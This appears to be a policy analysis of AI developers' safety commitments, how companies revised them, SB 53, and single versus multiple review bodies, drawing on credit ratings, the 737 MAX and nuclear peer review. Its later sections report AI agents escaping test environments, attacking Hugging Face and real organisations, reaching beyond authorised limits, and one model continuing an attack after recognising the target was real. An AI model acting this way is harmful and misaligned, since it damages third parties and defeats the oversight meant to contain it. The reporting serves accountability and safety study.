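Eight more companies joined the original seven White House signatories in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen by dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it.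 A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results section. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which the text lists among eleven companies that scored zero, but which has full marks in one chart. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

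A zero here is weak evidence that a company broke its promise, because it means the researchers found no adequate public document, and the companies had never promised to publish one. Some had good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights, and some signatories hardly develop models at all.

The scores for public reporting are better evidence of whether companies kept their commitments, because this was the only commitment to disclose information to the public, so a missing document could itself be a breach. Companies averaged 64%, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. However, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than earlier ones, and the researchers scored each company's leading model, which may not always have met that condition.

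High scores can mislead too. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but eight of the sixteen made no models that produce either. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also promotes the models. Two of the researchers scored each item separately and agreed 76% of the time before discussing their differences. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as the one to "empower" trust and safety teams, which a judge would also find hard to assess.

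Later gradings instead measure what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a demanding benchmark for a young field. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%. The paper also found that the frameworks' wording is often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company kept its commitments.

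The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to grading conduct. In July, seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The grades combine 37 indicators of safety practice, a few of which reward companies for cooperating with the institute, for example by answering its survey. The index uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

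Nobody has yet checked the safety frameworks promise by promise, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the frameworks are recent, little information about compliance is public, and there are no standard external audits.

### Missed steps and moved lines

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four ways it had fallen short. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic had also changed the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, and in one area it had not designed its tests around the promised safety margin for further scaling.

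Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe of the three-day delay, but the missing elicitation methods are more worrying, because a test that does not draw out a model's ability can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic promised to track those gaps systematically, but it dealt with the other three shortfalls mainly by rewriting or clarifying the policy. It doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The argument is reasonable, but the change also loosened the deadline that Anthropic had missed by three days.

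Anthropic narrowed another commitment in May 2025. Its ASL-3 Security Standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. On 14 May, eight days before it activated ASL-3, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The timing suggests that Anthropic could not meet the wider standard in time, though it may have decided that the original wording covered more than it had intended. Anthropic announced the change and published a marked-up text, but an auditor who checked the company against its policy at the end of May would have used the narrower standard.

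Critics have reported most of the cases involving other developers. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, describes xAI's promise in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model made for coding. According to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), xAI had replaced the numerical threshold with general criteria for acceptable risk by June 2026.

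Gallagher's complaint about Google is harder to judge. In February 2026 Google updated its "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then that Google had run additional ones and found the model safe to launch. If Google did run them, it may have kept its promise, but the only evidence outsiders have is its own statement.

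The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases cannot show how often developers break their promises. Zhu's study gives a better idea of how often developers change them. It tracks each commitment through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

Zhu relied on Claude models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. The count gives a footnote the same weight as a pledge to pause, and it leaves out 173 new commitments. Still, three repeat runs and two other Claude models produced similar results on the direction of change. A developer can therefore comply fully with its current framework after abandoning much of what it first promised.

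### Restraint that no court ordered

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also gave up training time and at least one planned product, at a cost that neither has published.

OpenAI learned in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

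OpenAI announced another pause after an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the company would stop all other training, evaluation and use in which its most capable models were given tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

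Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

| Restraint in 2026 | What came before it | Relevant commitment | Legal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI pauses training, August** | The attack on Hugging Face | To halt development at Critical | An FTC inquiry, not yet public |
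| **Anthropic pauses higher-risk training, August** | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | None that clearly required a pause | The same inquiry |
| **OpenAI pauses training and tool use, September** | An agent's escape during training | To halt development at Critical | The FTC inquiry and a Senate inquiry |
| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September** | Poor results in internal tests | To have adequate safeguards before deployment | The same inquiries |
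| **Anthropic pauses general releases, November** | Safety work falling behind development, by its own account | To consider a pause seriously | FTC subpoenas and California's suit against OpenAI |

Incidents best explain the timing of the restraints. The first three each came within weeks of agents getting into systems they were not supposed to access, and both companies had practical reasons to stop training models they could not contain.

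OpenAI's commitments probably also influenced its actions, since its framework had already set a danger level and a consequence for reaching it. But the company restarted its largest run four days before it declared Astra Critical. That is hard to explain if the promise to halt was determining its decisions, unless OpenAI sincerely believed that its new protections satisfied that promise. Anthropic's one remaining promise to delay applies too narrowly to explain its pause in August.

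Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 is a clearer case of a commitment affecting what a company does. There had been no accident or lawsuit. Anthropic adopted the safeguards because its policy called for them, although it had just made the security requirements easier to meet.

Expected legal action is the hardest influence to assess. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and any company whose software had broken into another's servers would expect lawsuits, regardless of its safety framework. SB 53's penalties are probably too small to have mattered much by themselves. Minutes and emails from the time could show what managers were worried about, and California's suit may eventually make some of them public.

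The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging of the five, because the reported reason was a test result rather than harm to an outsider. But by then OpenAI's managers had spent two months dealing with the consequences of an attack. The record gives little reason to expect the same caution from a developer that has not had a public accident.

### Framework texts before and after SB 53

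Once a framework is enforceable, a developer risks a violation wherever it says it "will" do something, so a careful lawyer might suggest "may" instead. If developers make such changes, their frameworks should have become weaker after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

Zhu's figures do not show such a change. Before that date, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, compared with 72% afterwards. New commitments became more common. Zhu's counts for each revision add up to 52 additions and 113 weakenings before the law took effect, and 121 additions and 117 weakenings after it. However, Meta's 2026 revision alone accounted for 57 of the later additions, and some developers may only have been adding topics that the law requires. Developers could also have prepared for SB 53 before it took effect. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from the comparison.

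Developers loosened their commitments in some of the most important ways while no statute made frameworks binding. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". In April 2025 OpenAI dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, and kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. In September 2025, shortly before California's governor signed SB 53, the company changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Its next revision, made after the law took effect, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

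The law's influence is easier to see in how companies divide their promises between documents. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said much of it evolved from practices it had followed for years. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In May 2026, OpenAI separated its legal document from its Preparedness Framework.

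This is the best evidence that legal risk makes promises thinner. A company that publishes two frameworks within a few months has roughly the same scientific knowledge and the same competitors for both, but it chooses which one to designate for the regulator. The detailed documents stayed public, though, so separating them reduced what California could easily enforce but not what the companies had promised overall. A company might also want to keep a frequently revised policy outside a law that requires a published justification for each material change.

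Anthropic later moved some commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy to its compliance framework. Until February 2026, the policy called for plans to audit the company's security, which Anthropic expected to include independent validation of its risk assessments, sampling of its controls and attacks by expert testers. According to Zhu, all that remains is a sentence in the compliance framework in which Anthropic says it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic can now be penalized for breaking the commitment, but it could satisfy it with much less work.

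The compliance framework is also harder for outsiders to track. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts it. Anyone who suspects the company breached an earlier version would have to find a saved copy or rely on an attorney general to subpoena one.

A legal minimum can also become a company's target. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and wrote in its changelog that it had adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The European code's minimum is also one review every twelve months.

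### Other reasons for vague wording

A developer may change a commitment because the science has changed. If it discovers that its test measures the wrong thing, it should drop the number attached to that test. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be pragmatic while so much is uncertain, but they add that outsiders can't tell sensible adaptation from backsliding when a company doesn't explain its changes.

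A promise also becomes harder to keep as models approach the point where it applies. This explains Anthropic's change to its security standard eight days before the standard took effect, and much of the February 2026 rewrite, better than fear of a lawsuit does. Competition adds to the difficulty.

Some vague language may come from regulators. The criteria that replaced xAI's number refer to "systemic risk", the term used in European law, so the company may have been copying the regulator's vocabulary. Developers may also be vague to protect secrets, since a precise account of how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them.

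California's AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data, and the responses of three companies suggest that developers under the same law still choose how much to disclose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted a short document with high-level descriptions, Google covered all its generative AI services in a similarly brief statement, and Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every requirement.

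A researcher could separate legal risk from these other causes by comparing each company's enforceable document with its voluntary one over several years. If legal risk is responsible, the enforceable document should grow vaguer while the voluntary one stays precise. If the science or the competition is responsible, both should change together. So far, only Anthropic and OpenAI have a clear pair of documents to compare, and Anthropic has loosened its voluntary one too.

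### Privacy policies and company forecasts

In the 1990s most American websites could choose whether to have a privacy policy, but the FTC could sue a company that broke the promises in its policy. It brought its first such internet case, against GeoCities, in 1998. Privacy disclosures became more common despite the risk of a suit. In the FTC's 1998 survey, 14% of the commercial websites sampled said anything about how they used personal information, and in its 2000 survey 88% did.

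The FTC's lawsuits plainly did not prevent the increase, but they cannot explain all of it, because companies were also trying to avoid new legislation. The policies often covered little, however. In 2000, only 20% of the sampled sites at least partly covered all four of the FTC's basic principles (notice, choice, access and security).

Privacy policies also grew longer without becoming much more informative. Amos and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, collected more than a million policies from two decades of archived web pages. The typical policy had doubled in length and become a school grade harder to read, yet policies still under-reported the tracking technology on the sites. Defensive lawyers may be partly responsible, but so may companies' increasingly complex uses of data.

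Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, lists what companies must tell people about their data. In *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2020), Linden and colleagues compared 6,278 privacy policies from before and after the regulation took effect. The later versions covered more practices and were, on average, more specific, though some companies covered more topics by being vaguer about each.

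A company subject to a ban on deception is safest if it says little or speaks vaguely, because a vague statement is hard to prove false. But if the law requires the company to disclose particular facts, vagueness can itself be a violation. SB 53 falls between these two kinds of law, because it requires developers to address ten matters but does not specify how precisely they must do so.

Evidence from financial markets gives more support to the concern about a chilling effect. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied 827 class actions that accused companies of misleading investors, and found that the companies gave investors less information afterwards. In 1995, Congress reduced the legal risk of issuing forecasts by protecting those that carry suitable warnings. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) examined 523 technology and pharmaceutical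 firms and found that more of them issued forecasts after the change, and issued them more often.

Forecasts, like safety commitments, are statements about the future, so these results deserve some weight. But a company can usually control whether it runs a promised test, whereas it cannot control next year's earnings. A chilling effect is therefore most likely for commitments about outcomes, such as keeping a risk low, and least likely for commitments to take a specific step.

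### What doctors and pilots report

Penalties might also discourage a developer from admitting its mistakes. Anthropic published its list of lapses in 2024, when no statute penalised a late evaluation. Under SB 53 the same admission could be evidence of a violation.

Doctors face a similar choice after a medical error. Thomas Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and in Canada, where malpractice suits are less common. Doctors in the two countries had similar attitudes to telling patients about errors, and those who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. The survey measured only stated attitudes, and doctors may disclose errors less often than their answers suggest.

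Reassurance about legal risk may not produce many more reports. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only 14% of the cases in which Medicare patients came to harm. In 62% of all cases, staff had not thought the event needed reporting. A better definition of what to report would have helped more than a promise of legal protection. The disagreement over how many losses of control OpenAI should have reported suggests that AI companies have a similar problem.

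Openness does not always bring more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims afterwards fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so the programme may explain only part of the drop.

Aviation has done the most to protect people who report safety problems. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots, invited them to submit reports, but many distrusted an agency that could also punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over the reports in 1976 and removes names before sharing them. It received about 4,800 reports a year in the early years and now receives around 100,000. The increase does not show how much confidentiality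 helped, because air traffic also grew and there was no comparable group of pilots without protection.

If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA can still find a violation but normally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation. The rules of flight remain enforceable, which suggests that regulators can keep penalties and still get candid reports.

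California has adopted part of this approach. For models used only inside a company, amendments to SB 53 replaced public risk assessments with confidential summaries for the state, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. But the law does not promise a lower penalty to a developer that reports its own breach. With such a rule, Anthropic could have reported its three-day delay promptly and paid nothing, while a developer that concealed the same delay would have faced the full penalty.

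The rule would work less well for a breach that nobody else was likely to discover. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, so reporting it is an easy form of self-protection. A developer that skipped an elicitation method may be the only one who knows, so it would have the same reason to report only if an auditor or a whistleblower had a good chance of finding out.

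## When reliance on one review body becomes a cost

A developer has little reason to admit that it skipped a test if its auditor never looks for such lapses, and when one body does all the reviewing, there may be nobody else looking for them. A shared error is a mistake that several reviews make because they rely on the same tests, data, people or funding. Relying on a single body makes shared errors more likely, but it also has advantages.

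Skilled reviewers are scarce. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can hack, has about 45 employees and works for several leading developers. If five rival review bodies split such a small pool of specialists, some might have nobody who could tell a good test from a misleading one.

A single body is also less likely to leak secrets. If each reviewer has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance that at least one of five leaks is almost 10%. One body can apply the same standard to every developer, and developers cannot look for a more lenient reviewer. If it wrongly approves a model, it is clearly responsible, whereas several reviewers may each be less careful because they assume the others are checking.

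These advantages shrink as others depend more on the review body. If its specialists misunderstand a danger, their mistake affects every release they approve. A reviewer with only four or five possible clients can hardly afford to lose one, and even a reviewer that takes no money from developers may need their goodwill to get access.

Other organizations also lose expertise when they rely on one review body. A regulator that has accepted the body's conclusions for years has little reason to keep engineers who could check them. The developer can shut down questions about a worrying test result by saying that independent experts cleared the model. If the body then fails badly, it may keep its role because nobody else has the staff and access to take over.

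### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer misses a serious fault 20% of the time. If a model needs approval from two such reviewers, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the fault only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But reviewers who use the same tests will often make the same mistakes. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment, because one flood can disable two generators. In 1975 Karl Fleming, a reliability engineer, proposed a simple way of estimating such failures. Applied to reviewers, it puts the chance that both miss the fault at about

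**βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²**

Q is the chance that one reviewer misses a fault, and β is the share of those misses that have a cause that affects both reviewers. If Q is 0.2 and β is 0.5, there is a 10% chance that both reviewers miss the fault for a shared reason and a 1% chance that they both miss it independently. A faulty model passes 11% of the time, nearly three times as often as it would with fully independent reviewers.

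A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce the figure only from 11% to 10.1%, because it would repeat the mistakes the first two share. Keeping two reviewers and halving β would reduce it to about 7%. Money for more review is therefore usually better spent on a reviewer that works differently.

The rule for combining the reviewers' opinions matters even more. If the developer may choose whichever reviewer approves, a faulty model passes when either reviewer misses the fault. With independent reviewers this happens 36% of the time, so letting the developer choose makes two reviewers worse than one.

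| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Faulty model passes if both must approve | Faulty model passes if either approval is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 4% | 36% |
| **0.25** | 7.25% | 32.75% |
| **0.5** | 11% | 29% |
| **1** | 20% | 20% |

Private review bodies that compete for developers' business, as Ball proposed, would be closer to the right-hand column unless the government quickly closed the lenient ones.

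People often underestimate β. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program without consulting each other. Knight and Leveson then ran a million tests, and in 1,255 of them at least two versions failed together, far more than expected if the failures had been independent. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult. AI reviewers might also find the same parts of a problem difficult, even if they never speak to each other.

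Anyone could estimate β by giving two reviewers the same 100 files with known faults. If each missed 20 faults and their errors were independent, they would share about four misses. Eleven shared misses would suggest a β of about 0.5.

A second reviewer costs money and will sometimes hold back a safe model. Subtracting the formula above from Q gives the reduction in missed faults, which simplifies to (1 − β)Q × [1 − (1 − β)Q]. The second reviewer is worth its price if

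**b·H·(1 − β)Q·[1 − (1 − β)Q] > K + (1 − b)·g·C**

where b is the chance that the model has a serious fault, H is the harm if the fault gets through, K is the reviewer's fee, g is the extra chance of holding back a safe model and C is the cost of doing so.

In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of a fault that would do $1 billion of harm, the review fee is $1 million, and holding back a safe model costs $100 million. Each reviewer separately objects to 10% of safe models, so adding a second raises the chance of an objection from 10% to 19%. With β at 0.5, the second reviewer prevents $9 million of expected harm but costs $9.1 million, mostly through false alarms. An independent second reviewer would prevent $16 million of expected harm, easily enough to be worth the cost.

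If the harm were $10 billion, a second reviewer with a β of 0.9 would still prevent $19.6 million of expected harm, about twice what it costs. For catastrophic risks, a second reviewer is therefore usually worth the cost unless it repeats the first one's work. Making false alarms cheaper also helps. If an objection led to a quick $10 million recheck instead of a long delay, the second reviewer's total cost would fall to about $1.8 million, though it would prevent less harm if the people doing the recheck dismissed sound objections.

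### Three histories

#### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid Moody's, Standard & Poor's or Fitch to rate them. Many investors relied on the ratings instead of studying the loans. Regulators encouraged this by writing ratings into their rules on what some funds could buy and how much capital banks needed.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated that highly in 2006. The commission found that Moody's model put little weight on the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices.

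Investors could consult three rating agencies rather than one, but the agencies made similar mistakes. A Senate subcommittee found in 2011 that both Moody's and Standard & Poor's had used models with inadequate data on risky mortgages. A second rating therefore added much less reassurance than it seemed to. Banks could also take their business to a more generous agency, which pushed the agencies towards the right-hand column of the table.

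Credit rating agencies were difficult to replace because so many rules depended on their ratings. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove the ratings from their rules and find other ways of judging credit risk. The rating agencies remained dominant, and issuers still pay for most ratings.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approves aircraft designs, but it lets employees of some manufacturers check the designs on its behalf. It does this because it has long lacked the staff to check everything itself, and the manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft best. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

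In 2020 the House transportation committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported feeling undue pressure.

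The FAA had also become less able to notice the problem on its own. In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's approval, but some still had people who could act without it. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Europe's regulator then reviewed the redesigned aircraft itself and cleared it about two months after the FAA. Europe could do this only because it had kept its own engineers, though the review came too late to prevent the deaths.

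#### Peer review of nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry offers the best argument for a single body. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission recommended that the industry set safety standards and evaluate plants independently. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff borrowed from other plants. It gives the plant a confidential grade and tells the heads of the other companies how the plant did. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

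The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO and in 2011 recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. INPO's head had told the commission that the typical number of automatic shutdowns per plant fell from seven a year in the early 1980s to zero by 2010. Some of this drop came from stricter regulation and operators' growing experience, but a single body could also pass on lessons from one plant to all the others.

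INPO also had a regulator behind it. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing report, and the company's top executives left. INPO's expertise and the NRC's power to close the plant worked much better together.

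The NRC and the industry's own reviewers both missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, so having two review bodies did not prevent the error. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. An NRC task force found that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience elsewhere. The NRC had also let the plant postpone an inspection, and its inspector general found that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced that decision.

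INPO's success may be hard to repeat in AI. Most nuclear companies sold power in separate regions and had little to lose from helping each other, while an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. An AI disaster could also hurt the whole industry, but developers compete for the same customers and can gain a lot by releasing a model first. That gives them more reason than the nuclear companies had for keeping lessons to themselves.

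### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has gained duties as the company has revised its policy. It elects and can remove a majority of the directors, advises them and management, and receives briefings and Risk Reports. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it can also declare a report too heavily redacted and request an outside review. The reviewers need its approval, as does any report that relies on marginal risk, and the Trust advises on changes to the policy.

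Each of these powers makes sense alone, but together they mean that one misjudgement can affect several decisions. If the trustees underestimated a particular danger, they might choose directors who also underestimated it, approve a report that neglected it and accept outside reviewers who didn't specialise in it. Both the board and the Trust must approve a report that relies on marginal risk, but their judgements aren't independent because the Trust elects most of the board. If each missed 20% of faults and 90% of those misses were shared, both would miss about 18% of faults.

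Anthropic and its critics disagree about how independent the Trust is. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements meant to insulate them from financial interest in the company. The Trust has used its main power, which is to appoint directors to Anthropic's board. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority.

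Critics worry more about who can overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" to protect investors. The required majority was to grow over time. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to this power and to a provision that lets the company and some long-standing stockholders enforce the Trust agreement.

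Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October as part of its plan to sell shares to the public, describes the Trust as "intended to operate as an independent body". The seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

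The company also has some influence over who the trustees are. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment. Consultation doesn't give Anthropic a veto, and trustees need to know something about the company, but trustees who regularly consult its managers may come to see risks as the managers do.

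Anthropic has the better case on financial interest, because trustees own no stake in the company, but its critics have the better one on final control, because the people who can overrule the Trust include those with the most to gain from growth. Using that power would be awkward, however, because the public would soon know that Anthropic had overruled its own safeguard. A listed American company must normally report the result of a stockholder vote within four business days.

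The Trust's power has weakened another check. Because the Trust controls a majority of board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

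Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That matters less if the trustees use their power to call in technical reviewers, but it is difficult for them to recognise when they need to without some technical expertise of their own.

### One evaluator, four developers

The clearest recent example of shared error in AI comes from Irregular, an evaluator that supplies tests and results but doesn't judge whether developers keep their commitments. A review body that relied on Irregular's results could still repeat its mistakes.

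In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic was the first to find its cases, after OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs had reached three outside organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access.

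In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

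OpenAI (2026) said Irregular had notified it on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI stressed that this was separate from the Hugging Face attack, in which its agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape a closed environment. Meta gave a similar explanation, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*, which relays a BBC report. Google came last, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

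| Developer | What its models entered | The developer's explanation | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | The systems of three organisations | A misunderstanding with Irregular left internet access open | 30 July |
| **OpenAI** | One website | A misconfigured test environment | 4 August |
| **Meta** | Another organisation's systems | A "misconfiguration" by the tester | Early August |
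| **Google** | The systems of three companies | Gemini broke in inadvertently during testing in May | September |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* accepts that a human oversight led to the overlapping name and that internet access was left open by mistake. It attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue, which began in a "single evaluation scenario". In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. The company usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests.

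Irregular's account does not fully match Anthropic's, in which the three incidents involved three different scenarios. The two companies may be counting differently, because all three incidents depended on the open connection, while Irregular's post mainly discusses the overlapping name. But Irregular has not said publicly how many incidents there were, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts thought its post left key questions unanswered.

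Four announcements by rival companies that appeared to show models escaping control were largely evidence of one badly configured test. Counting them as independent would be the same mistake as an investor counting two credit ratings as two separate checks. The models' behaviour still matters, because Opus 4.7 carried on attacking after recognising that its target was real.

Because developers shared an evaluator, Irregular could warn its other clients within days of hearing about the problem from Anthropic on 27 July. The public had to wait longer. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular later said it had told all the relevant developers in late July. It says it waited out of respect for its clients' own disclosure processes. That is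 normal for a contractor, but a review body that owed the public an answer could not reasonably wait for each developer's permission.

Adding another evaluator will not necessarily solve the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in one of its own tests and found 19 cases in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the test's limits. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three more events in October, during tests involving a firm called Trajectory Labs. Evaluators with no staff in common can still fail in the same way if they all test dangerous models on the open internet.

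An unnamed source told Semafor that Irregular now runs its tests with no internet connection. This makes another accident less likely, but Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Several developers may now lose the same evidence at once because of one supplier's decision.

### Signs of too much reliance

A simple sign of overreliance is that several developers' safety reports cite the same organisation's tests for the same risk. METR has a good reputation but deserves watching for this reason. It investigated the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic was in talks with it about reviewing the Irregular incidents, and OpenAI has hired it to assess the company's largest training run. If METR misunderstood one of the ways models deceive testers, the mistake could affect at least two developers.

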